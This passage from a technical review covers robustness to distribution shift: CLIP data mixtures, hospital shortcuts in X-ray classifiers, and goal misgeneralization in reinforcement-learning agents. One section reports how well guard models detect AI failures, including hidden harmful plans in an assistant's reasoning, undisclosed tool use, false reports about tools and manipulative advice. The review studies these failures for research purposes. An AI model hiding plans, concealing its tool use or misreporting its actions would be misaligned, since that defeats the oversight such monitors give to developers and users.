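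The training distribution is therefore the remaining explanation for CLIP's robustness. The result also limits how much of that robustness can come from captions linking different domains. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers train on images that nobody has sorted into classes.

Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a "more diverse" distribution. They show that replacing ImageNet images with Flickr images improves robustness, but they do not measure diversity, and the two collections differ in other ways. The gain could instead come from the Flickr images resembling the shifted test sets more closely.

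### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

If diversity alone explained robustness, combining several data sources should help. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training CLIP models on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned images, including YFCC, LAION and pictures from Wikipedia, Reddit and the photo agency Shutterstock, and evaluating them without fine-tuning. Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy.

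A mixture of 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION produced a line between those of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it gradually from one to the other. Using all 30 million images produced the same pattern, so doubling the data did not compensate for the less robust source.

To explain this, Nguyen and colleagues extend the toy model of accuracy on the line by giving each data source its own direction θ instead of the shared μ. A linear classifier trained on the source has weights equal to θ plus noise that shrinks as the number of examples grows. The ID and OOD test sets have directions θ₁ and θ₂ and signal-to-noise ratios ρ₁² and ρ₂². The probit of the accuracy on each test set is that set's ρ times the cosine of the angle between the weights and the set's direction.

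The noise in the weights is again almost perpendicular to both test directions, so it reduces both cosines by the same factor, which cancels in the slope of the line:

slope = ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ) / (ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ))

The slope therefore depends on the source but not on the number of examples. When a developer mixes two sources, θ becomes the weighted average of their θ values. The numerator and denominator of the new slope are then each a sum of contributions from the two sources, so if the denominators are positive, the new slope lies between the two original slopes.

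However, an intermediate slope does not mean intermediate accuracy. In the example with cats and dogs, let the first coordinate represent shape and the second the setting. Source A shows cats mostly indoors and has direction (4, 3), and source B shows them mostly outdoors and has direction (4, −3). The ID test matches source A, while in the OOD test the setting is uninformative, which gives the direction (1, 0). With ρ = 2 on both tests and enough data to make the noise negligible, the results are:

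| Training data | Direction of weights | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | (4, 3) | 97.7% | 94.5% | 0.80 |
| Source B | (4, −3) | 71.2% | 94.5% | 2.86 |
| Equal mixture | (4, 0) | 94.5% | 97.7% | 1.25 |

The mixture has an intermediate slope but the highest OOD accuracy, because the two shortcuts cancel. The theorem shows that mixing cannot make a model more robust, relative to its ID accuracy, than the better source does alone, but it does not show that mixing lowers accuracy under a shift. A mixture may also be sensible when a developer does not know which shift to expect, since no source was best on every shift.

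The experiments provide some evidence against the richer-features account. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the outputs of two CLIP models, one trained on YFCC and the other on LAION. The combined predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on a mixture of the two datasets. If joint training had produced more robust features than either source alone, the single model should have been above that line.

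Making a dataset less varied can even help. Nguyen and colleagues prove, in the same linear setting, that keeping examples more often when a more robust model agrees with them moves the slope towards that model's. LAION's creators similarly used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not fully justify this method, partly because nobody had measured the robustness of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

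### Two hospitals

Adding a second data source can also create a shortcut that neither source contains on its own. Medical imaging is a natural place to look for this problem, because detectors often have to work at hospitals that did not supply their training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of transfer in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems.

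Suppose that 40% of the patients at hospital A have fluid around the lungs, compared with 6% at hospital B. One visible sign is correct for 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones at both hospitals, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 4 when present and divides them by 4 when absent. For a patient with the sign, the odds are

hospital A: (0.40/0.60) × 4 = 2.67, a probability of 73%

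hospital B: (0.06/0.94) × 4 = 0.26, a probability of 20%

A network that recognizes the hospital, perhaps from marks left by the scanner, will therefore never diagnose the disease at B if it requires a probability above 50%. If it could not recognize the hospital, it would use the average rate, which is 23% if the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and give every patient with the sign a 54% probability of having the disease. The table shows the accuracy for each group.

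| Group | Trained on A only | Trained on both, recognizes the hospital | Trained on both, cannot recognize the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A, healthy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B, ill | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| B, healthy | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Adding hospital B's data to the training set lowers worst-group accuracy from 80% to 0%, although average accuracy at B rises from 80% to 94%. The shortcut can also lower average accuracy if the disease rate changes. If hospital B opened a ward where 40% of the patients were ill, the network that recognizes the hospital would classify 60% of them correctly, while the one trained only on A would still classify 80% correctly.

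Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found the same pattern in four large collections of chest X-rays. In two of them, the rates of fluid around the lungs are close to the disease rates in the example. For each of nine diagnostic labels and every ordered pair of collections, they trained one network on the first collection and another on both, then tested each network on both collections. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), and in 51% when they kept the total number of images fixed. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining did not prevent the problem.

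In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups where the hospital shortcut gives the correct diagnosis and fell for the others, as in the table. The shortcut seems to matter most when the disease is hard to see. Adding data almost always helped networks detect an enlarged heart but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which was the harder task.

Worst-group accuracy may exaggerate the damage. In the example, the network still gives patients at hospital B a 20% probability of disease if they have the sign and 1.6% if they do not. Lowering the threshold for hospital B to 10% would restore the original accuracy in every group. Compton and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy because averages can hide a failure to detect disease at one hospital, but it does not distinguish a network that has lost the medical signal from one with an unsuitable threshold.

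Balancing the disease rates removes the correlation between hospital and disease but can waste a lot of data. In the example, a developer would have to discard 85% of hospital B's images to raise its disease rate from 6% to 40%. In the X-ray experiments, balancing often helped, but some networks trained on balanced data had lower worst-group accuracy than those trained on one or both original collections.

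### Choosing what to add

Developers could try to predict whether a new source will help by comparing it with the test data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, study this approach using records from intensive care units, where the task is to predict which patients will die. In a simple version of their model, the distance between training and test data is the weighted average of each source's distance from the test data. If 1,000 examples have a distance of 0.1 and a developer adds 9,000 with a distance of 0.5, the new distance is

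0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46

Real measures of distance don't combine this simply, but the paper proves that, for a broad family of them, adding a sufficiently distant source increases the overall distance. This greater shift can offset the benefit of more examples. Adding data from another hospital sometimes reduced accuracy, both overall and for the worst subgroup.

Reducing the distance between the training and test data does not always improve worst-group accuracy. In the X-ray experiments, adding images from one of the two hospitals in the test reduced this distance, but worst-group accuracy often fell. A developer therefore also has to check whether the source of the data predicts the label.

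The compute needed to test every combination of sources grows quickly with the number of sources. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) describes the problem as choosing the set of external sources that gives the highest accuracy for one target subgroup. With 11 candidate hospitals, there are 2,048 sets to compare.

### Varied examples for safety classifiers

More varied data also had mixed effects on guard models, which read conversations between people and AI assistants and flag unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models as guard models and tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from the training data. They then added some of these kinds to the training data and tested on the others.

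Training on one kind of failure sometimes improved detection of another, but this could be only because the two kinds were similar. To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, the experiment compared two ways of using the other six kinds. In the first, six separate guard models were each trained with one additional kind, and a conversation counted as detected if any of them flagged it. In the second, a single model was trained on all six kinds together. If variety itself helps, the single model should detect more.

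The table shows the percentage of unsafe conversations detected by guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Each model wrongly flags 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Failure left out of training | No additional data | Any of six separate models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden harmful plans in the assistant's reasoning | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
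| Undisclosed use of software tools | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| False reports about software tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Advice that subtly controls the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Insecure computer code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Combining the data greatly improved detection of hidden plans and undisclosed tool use, but made little difference or reduced detection for other kinds of failure. Detection of hidden plans improved in all six language models tested. Insecure code remained almost undetectable, perhaps because none of the other kinds of failure resembles it.

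The comparison favours the separate models because each can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%. There could therefore be a modest benefit of variety despite the small differences in the table. But adding data sometimes made a model worse even at the same error rate. For the smallest Gemma model, training on all six other kinds lowered detection of controlling advice from 72.0% to 68.6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone to catch new failures.

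### Quantity against variety

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the quantity of pretraining data matters most, while the teams led by Fang and Nguyen conclude that its distribution does. Much of this disagreement arises because the groups varied different things.

Ramanujan and colleagues define quantity as the number of images a model sees before fine-tuning on another task. In the experiments that Fang and colleagues cite, quantity is the number of examples drawn from the task's own training distribution. More pretraining images can improve what a model has learned before fine-tuning, while more task examples mostly move it along the task's existing linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

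The effect of quantity also depends on the range of dataset sizes compared. On the camera traps, the benefit appeared as pretraining data grew from 5,000 to about a million images. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and these fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet. In a separate experiment without fine-tuning, they increased CLIP's training set from 10 million to 100 million pairs and found no significant change in the line for ImageNet-V2 or for sketches. Quantity therefore seems to matter only up to a certain dataset size, which depends on the shift.

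Below that size, quantity and variety are hard to separate. The subset of 5,000 ImageNet images has only five per class, so it also contains fewer backgrounds, viewpoints and lighting conditions than the full set. A cleaner test of quantity would add images without adding variety. The concept-grid experiments did this, and accuracy still dropped sharply on unseen combinations.

The tests of variety by Ramanujan and colleagues were also fairly mild. Cutting the subclasses in each of 16 broad classes from 12 to 4 still leaves photographs of 64 kinds of things. Switching from photographs to fractals was a much larger change, and it had a large effect.

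Without fine-tuning, CLIP models trained on YFCC and those trained on LAION fell on different lines on ImageNet-R and sketches, but after fine-tuning on the camera traps, they fell on the same line. Fine-tuning may have removed the difference, or the shift to new cameras may not reveal it, just as ImageNet-V2 did not reveal differences among the six sources.

The two papers' practical recommendations are more alike than their conclusions. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest finding a few sources that improve robustness on the task, then collecting as much data as possible from them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest testing each source separately and using more data from the better ones. Both approaches require a developer to know something about the expected shift.

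### What "diverse" has to mean

The number of images, classes or sources is a poor measure of the diversity that the theories require. Input coverage requires a reasonable share of the pretraining inputs to resemble the test inputs, and task coverage requires labels that depend on different features. Adding dog breeds to a dataset that already has many animals and objects may add little of either kind of coverage, so the lack of an effect in the subclass experiment does not refute these accounts.

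In the richer-features account, variety helps only if it makes shortcuts less reliable. The data from the second hospital creates a new shortcut instead, and sketches of only some of the test classes probably created one for CLIP too.

For contrastive pretraining, the new data must also connect the right classes across domains. In the wildlife camera data, however, estimated connectivity did not predict the small gain. Researchers can estimate some of these properties for a known task and shift, but not for a web dataset in general. Ramanujan and colleagues leave open how to define and measure diversity in such datasets.

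## Does varied training prevent agents from learning the wrong goal?

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, such as moves in a game, and receives rewards for some of the results. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that the agent collects more reward. Under a distribution shift, an agent can fail by getting stuck or moving at random. It can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this second failure goal misgeneralization.

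This is a hard case for the coverage explanation because the agents in the experiments had plenty of varied training. Most of them trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels and could find their way through new ones. Labelled examples of the test inputs show the right answer for those inputs, but several goals can fit all the rewards an agent receives. The agent's own actions also affect which situations it meets, and the situations that would expose a wrong goal may be too rare to affect its average reward.

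"Goal" here describes an agent's behaviour, and neither definition below requires the network to represent a goal internally. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is better explained by heading for some target or by following a fixed rule for reacting to the square in front of it. In a small grid, they constructed the path of a policy that kept going to the target's old position, and their method gave it a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorized one route and otherwise wandered got 7%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the agent still be able to achieve the intended goal.

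### What the agents pursued

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they put it elsewhere in the test, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. They found similar failures in three kinds of maze:

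| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow line earns the reward | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of cases |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

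In the last game, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but a waste of time when there are twice as many keys as chests.

Varied layouts do not prevent goal misgeneralization, and they may be necessary for it. An agent trained on only a few levels tends to memorize sequences of moves, so it would probably fail in a new level without pursuing any goal. The CoinRun levels lacked variety in the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralization fell sharply, and it fell further as they raised the share.

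Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level could find it anywhere in a test level. The coin's position in training only had to vary enough to make reaching the coin different from reaching the end of the level, without covering every position used in testing.

The amount of variety needed differs between games. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent did better as the region grew, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This may be because the corner is near the cheese when the region is small, so the agent loses little reward by going there first.

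### Several goals fit the same rewards

In the maze with coloured objects, the rewards didn't distinguish between pursuing a colour and pursuing a shape. Going to the yellow gem is a mistake only if the developer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects.

Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns from Alice's past choices how to book her flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that explain her choices. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), but the assistant learns (1, −5, 2). The first three flights in the table are the options in one of those past choices, in which Alice picked A. The last two are the options in a new choice.

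| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights lead the assistant to choose A in the first case, but in the second the wrong weights lead it to book the expensive night flight. Alice chose the only non-stop flight in every training example, and adding more examples like these would not correct the weights. A single example of her choosing D over E would rule the wrong weights out. As with task diversity, the examples have to differ in ways that distinguish the right weights from the wrong ones.

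When several goals fit the training rewards, the one an agent learns depends on its network and on how the network receives observations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese, which usually lies on a dish. The network receives the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. When six identical grids marked the dish, standard training produced mice that went to the dish instead of the cheese, unless the two were apart in enough of the training levels. With only one grid marking the dish, and the same levels and rewards, the mice made this mistake much less often.

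Even the parts of one agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, each agent has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted high reward near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

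The failure can also arise when researchers don't set out to produce it. Shah and colleagues examined an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that already knew the order. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its negative rewards, but following the partner had always worked in training. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners.

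Pretraining could favour the intended goal by determining what the task data leave open, but it does not always do so. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten solved examples of a task in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables and then evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3. The letters and numbers varied, but every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, even though the instructions had mentioned expressions with no unknowns.

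Current language models are far more capable than Gopher and would probably not make this mistake. The example involves no training on rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about language-model agents. But it shows that a model with very broad pretraining can copy a feature that happened to be constant in its examples.

### The agent affects which situations it meets

Unlike a classifier's predictions, an agent's actions change what it sees next. The density-ratio bound compares two fixed distributions, but the distribution of situations an agent encounters changes with its policy. A training set can therefore cover every starting position and still miss situations that arise only after the agent has acted well for a while.

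Shah and colleagues demonstrate this in a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it collides, it loses the shield instead, and the monster disappears. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

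Agents trained on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps were all tested on 200-step episodes. The starting grids were of the same kind, so only the length of the training episodes differed.

| Training episodes | Situations without monsters | Behaviour in the long test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | Very rare | Kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples |
| 100 steps | Common enough to learn from | Almost the same as after training on 200 steps |
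| 200 steps | Common | Mostly ignored shields once the monsters were gone |

During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when they are useful. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, a situation that the agent trained on short episodes had rarely seen. That agent had eaten some apples and had never received a reward for a shield, so its training contained information about the true goal. It still collected more shields than it needed, though it did not ignore the apples entirely.

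Longer episodes fixed the problem without any new levels. This is a clear success for varied training, but the variety that helped was in how far the game progressed, which a count of starting grids would not measure.

In a second experiment, the agent learned continuously in one world, with no resets and no separate test. It earned a reward for each tree it chopped down, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. With n trees standing out of a maximum of ten, the chance of a new tree was

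0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

This is about 29% with nine trees, 22% with five and 9% with one. With no trees, the chance was one in a million.

At first, the agent was so bad at chopping that the world stayed almost full of trees, and chopping faster always earned more, so the rewards fit both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once the agent became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most copies of the world and then received almost no reward for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues made it impossible for trees to regrow once all of them were gone, the agent could not benefit from anything it might have learned by cutting them all down.

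A developer could have prevented this by starting some worlds with few trees. But the developer would have needed to know in advance that a more skilled agent would make trees scarce.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

The third difficulty remains even when training includes situations that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse it using regret, the highest expected reward that any policy could get in a level minus the expected reward that the agent's policy gets. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal loses a substantial amount of true reward in it. In every other level, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly also earns the most true reward.

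Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and that total reward per level is between 0 and 1. One policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses 1 in each distinguishing level. Another pursues the right goal slightly imperfectly and loses 0.02 in every level.

| Policy | Regret in ordinary levels | Regret in distinguishing levels | Average regret in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
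| Wrong goal, perfect skill | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Right goal, slightly clumsy | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The policy with the wrong goal scores better on average in training than the policy with the right one. If the two goals call for different behavior in every level after deployment, the policy with the wrong goal loses all its reward, while the other still loses only 0.02.

The theorem about average reward generalizes the first row. Real training stops at a policy that is only approximately optimal, say within ε of the best average reward. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal perfectly. This policy loses no reward in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average regret is at most the share of distinguishing levels. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible under these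 conditions, but not how likely it is.

The density-ratio bound also applies to levels, because regret is never negative. If all the test levels are distinguishing, the bound guarantees a test regret of at most 0.02 only when the average training regret is at most 0.0002.

Minimizing worst-case regret avoids this problem. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, because it can choose its actions to suit each one. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum loses at most 0.02 in any level, so its average loss is also at most 0.02, however the mix of levels changes after deployment.

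This guarantee nearly restates the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of optimal under every possible distribution of levels exactly when its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum. An agent may also need far more training to reach a worst-case regret of 0.02 than an average regret of 0.02. The theorem is useful because it identifies low worst-case regret as the goal for training.

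The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. Any policy then has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5. A policy that also has a regret of 0.5 in levels with visible cheese has the same worst-case regret, so minimizing worst-case regret does not train the agent to do better in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined objective from other work could address this.

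Maximizing reward in the worst-case levels, instead of minimizing worst-case regret, does not work. The lowest rewards occur in levels that no agent can solve, for instance because walls surround the cheese. In one experiment, about 80% of the levels that such a method selected for training were unsolvable, and its agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. Regret is zero in unsolvable levels, so a method that selects levels with high regret does not favor them.

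### Training on high-regret levels

No practical method can check every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that estimate the agent's regret in many levels, keep a list of the levels with the highest estimates, and train it on those levels more often. One method selects only from levels made by a fixed generator. A more flexible one also makes small random changes to the levels on its list. They compared both with standard training on levels drawn directly from the generator.

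The experiments used three small maze games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. The share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Standard training led to goal misgeneralization until that share reached about 10% in the corner and key games and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

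These methods worked by changing which levels the agent trained on. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the methods make those levels more common. If their share rises from 1% to 50%, the average regret of the wrong goal in the earlier table rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which makes training much more likely to correct it.

Training for longer was a poor substitute. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, standard training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after more than 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to optimal. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. (Regret-based runs of the same length took about twice as long, because estimating regret requires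 extra play.)

Most versions of regret-based training failed when distinguishing levels made up a very small share of those generated, because the generator seldom produced one for the method to find. In the main experiments, random changes to a level could alter the walls but not move the cheese, so they could produce more distinguishing levels only from existing ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed changes that moved the cheese, the flexible method succeeded even though the generator produced no distinguishing levels. This approach requires the developer to include the right kind of change among those allowed.

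The other weakness was the estimate of regret. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible reward in a level, which is usually unknown, so the practical estimate uses the highest reward the agent has obtained there. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 1, but the agent has never got more than 0.3 and now averages 0.25. Its true regret is 0.75, but the estimate is 0.05. An ordinary level in which the agent once got 0.95 and now averages 0.85 has an estimate of 0.10, so the method selects the ordinary level, although the first would be more useful.

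Something similar seems to have happened in the keys and chests game, where an agent rarely does well by chance in levels with few chests. The flexible method with practical estimates did worse there than standard training. With exact estimates, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were small, it was very robust in all three games at every share above zero.

All these methods also assume that the rewards are correct in the levels that distinguish one goal from another. This is easy to ensure when the goal is to reach cheese in a maze. For a more complex task, the developer's reward may be least reliable in the rare cases that separate two goals.

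### What robust agents must know

Theory also gives reason to think that sufficiently broad training teaches an agent what causes what in its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. In CoinRun, such a model would show that touching the coin, not the wall, produces the reward.

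The shifts are interventions, or outside changes to particular variables, such as moving an object. The agent knows which intervention has happened but cannot practise under it. The proof shows how to work out the causal model by observing when the agent changes its decision.

For instance, an agent must go left or right before it can see a coin, and earns 1 if it chooses the correct side. The coin is normally on the right with probability p. Someone now moves it to the right with probability q and otherwise leaves it where it was. The coin is then on the right with probability q + (1 − q)p, and the best choice changes from left to right when this reaches 0.5. If an optimal agent changes its choice at q = 0.375, then

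p = (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2

So we can infer the normal probability from the agent's behaviour without asking the agent for it. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may change its choice anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so we can only place p between about 0.16 and 0.24. The theorem extends this to whole networks of causes, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret when it is small.

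This supports a broader kind of coverage than including the test cases in training. To do well under all these interventions, an agent has to learn relations that hold across them, and a link between the coin and the end of the level breaks as soon as someone moves the coin. The theorem also explains why many similar levels are not enough. One generally cannot tell from observations alone which variable causes which, so the training data have to contain interventions, such as placing 2% of the coins at random, or other information that settles the question.

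However, the result does not guarantee that the agent learns the right goal. It assumes that the agent already has low regret under the true reward, and derives what the agent must then know. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any goal that depends on the same variables, including a wrong one. An agent could therefore know exactly what the coin does and still run to the wall. This kind of robustness requires causal knowledge, but the agent's goal also depends on the rewards it was trained with.

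The theorem also doesn't apply to most situations in the games above, because it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended, since this restriction mainly simplifies the proof. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a similar result and shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate outcome can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. How much an agent must learn therefore depends on how far ahead its task requires it to plan.

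The hardest condition to meet in practice is the range of shifts the agent must handle. The main theorem requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, though Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer shifts to require some causal knowledge too. Shah and colleagues point out that developers cannot easily anticipate every relevant kind of variety. In their hypothetical example, an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. It may learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange what she prefers, and keep suggesting them when she asks for a video call. Its training could include thousands of friends, restaurants and dates and still not distinguish the two goals.

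No one knows how often agents learn the wrong goal in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they and others designed many of the examples to produce this failure. The experiments show that a little of the right variety can prevent it, but in nearly all of them the researchers already knew which wrong goal to look for.

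## What each account predicts for the same shifts

Explaining why pretraining helped on a shift is easier than predicting whether it will. Developers need the prediction before deployment, so each account has to base it on a quantity they can measure in advance.

### What a developer could measure

| Account | Quantity | What the measurement requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of inputs | Density ratio, estimated by a domain classifier | Unlabelled test images and the pretraining data | Also detects harmless differences |
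| Coverage of tasks | Smallest eigenvalue of the average outer product of the heads | The true features and heads | Unknown outside simulations |
| Coverage of combinations | Share of combinations seen | A list of concepts and labels or captions for them | Omits concepts that nobody listed |
| Richer features | Accuracy of a new head on balanced data | Examples with known groups | Does not predict how the original head behaves |
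| Connected domains | Connectivity ratios α/γ and β/γ | Labelled images from both domains | Depends on the network used for the estimate |
| Behaviour where the data are silent | Density ratio, estimated by a domain classifier | Unlabelled test images and the fine-tuning data | Also detects harmless differences |
| Damage by fine-tuning | Alignment of the initial head with the correct one | The correct head | Only indirect substitutes exist |

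The domain classifier appears twice because two accounts involve comparing the test images with data, and the data differ between the accounts. Sketches resemble some images in a web dataset but few in ImageNet, so both accounts predict that web pretraining will help an ImageNet classifier recognize sketches.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained such classifiers on 100,000 ImageNet images and each shifted test set, and checked that the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies. Even so, their threshold is hard to interpret for ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so a density ratio of 0.2 corresponds to odds of

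0.2 × 100,000 / 10,000 = 2

or a 67% probability that the image comes from ImageNet. An image with a 60% probability of coming from ImageNet therefore counts as out-of-support. Some of the 8,080 images in that part may be ones that ImageNet could easily have contained.

The task-diversity eigenvalue is the least practical quantity to measure. A developer can instead merge some of the pretraining labels and see whether robustness falls, but that requires another pretraining run. Concept combinations are easy to count when the captions are public, and how often two concepts occur together predicted CLIP's accuracy well. But the count does not show whether the model's features are linearly factored, which determines whether the model can use the combinations it has seen.

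The connectivity estimates by Shen and colleagues require class labels in the new domain, and a developer who has those labels could measure accuracy there directly. The ratios are therefore more useful for choosing augmentations or extra domains than for predicting accuracy. The formula relating them to accuracy on DomainNet was also fitted to results that were already known.

Training a new head on balanced data takes minutes and directly tests whether the features contain what the task needs. The training error that remains after linear probing roughly indicates how much fine-tuning will damage the features. If the error is small, fine-tuning should change them little. But a head with low training error can still be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

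### Predictions and outcomes

The next table lists what each account predicts for seven shifts. "Gain" means pretraining or more varied training data should improve robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicts. A dash means the account makes no clear prediction.

| Shift | Coverage | Richer features | Connected domains | Behaviour where the data are silent | Damage by fine-tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
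| Changed group frequencies | No gain | Gain | – | No gain | – | Almost no gain |
| Photos to sketches | Gain if pretraining covers sketches | Gain | Gain if α and β exceed γ | Gain | Part of the gain lost | Large gain for some models; fine-tuning can reduce it |
| Near-copy of the test set | Little gain | Little gain | – | Gain by the classifier, none by eye | Little loss | At most 1.80 points |
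| Wildlife cameras | Gain if pretraining covers similar scenes | Gain | Unclear: α/γ is high, β/γ is below 1 | Gain | Some loss | Clear gain from ImageNet labels, under one point from contrastive pretraining |
| Hair colour in CelebA | No gain | Gain | – | No gain | – | Very little gain without balanced data |
| Unseen concept combinations | Gain if seen combinations are linked and features are factored | Gain | Gain if pairs link the right classes | Gain | – | Many successes with CLIP, near-total failure on Quickdraw |
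| Moved coin in CoinRun | Gain only if the coin moves in training | Gain only if the shortcut sometimes fails | – | Depends on the start | – | Failure with a fixed coin, far less with 2% of coins moved |

These predictions are easier to write down now that the outcomes are known. The conditional ones are weaker because they yield no forecast until someone has checked the condition. For example, "gain if pretraining covers sketches" is a forecast for a dataset that someone has searched for sketches, but not for an unexamined web collection.

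### Where the accounts disagree

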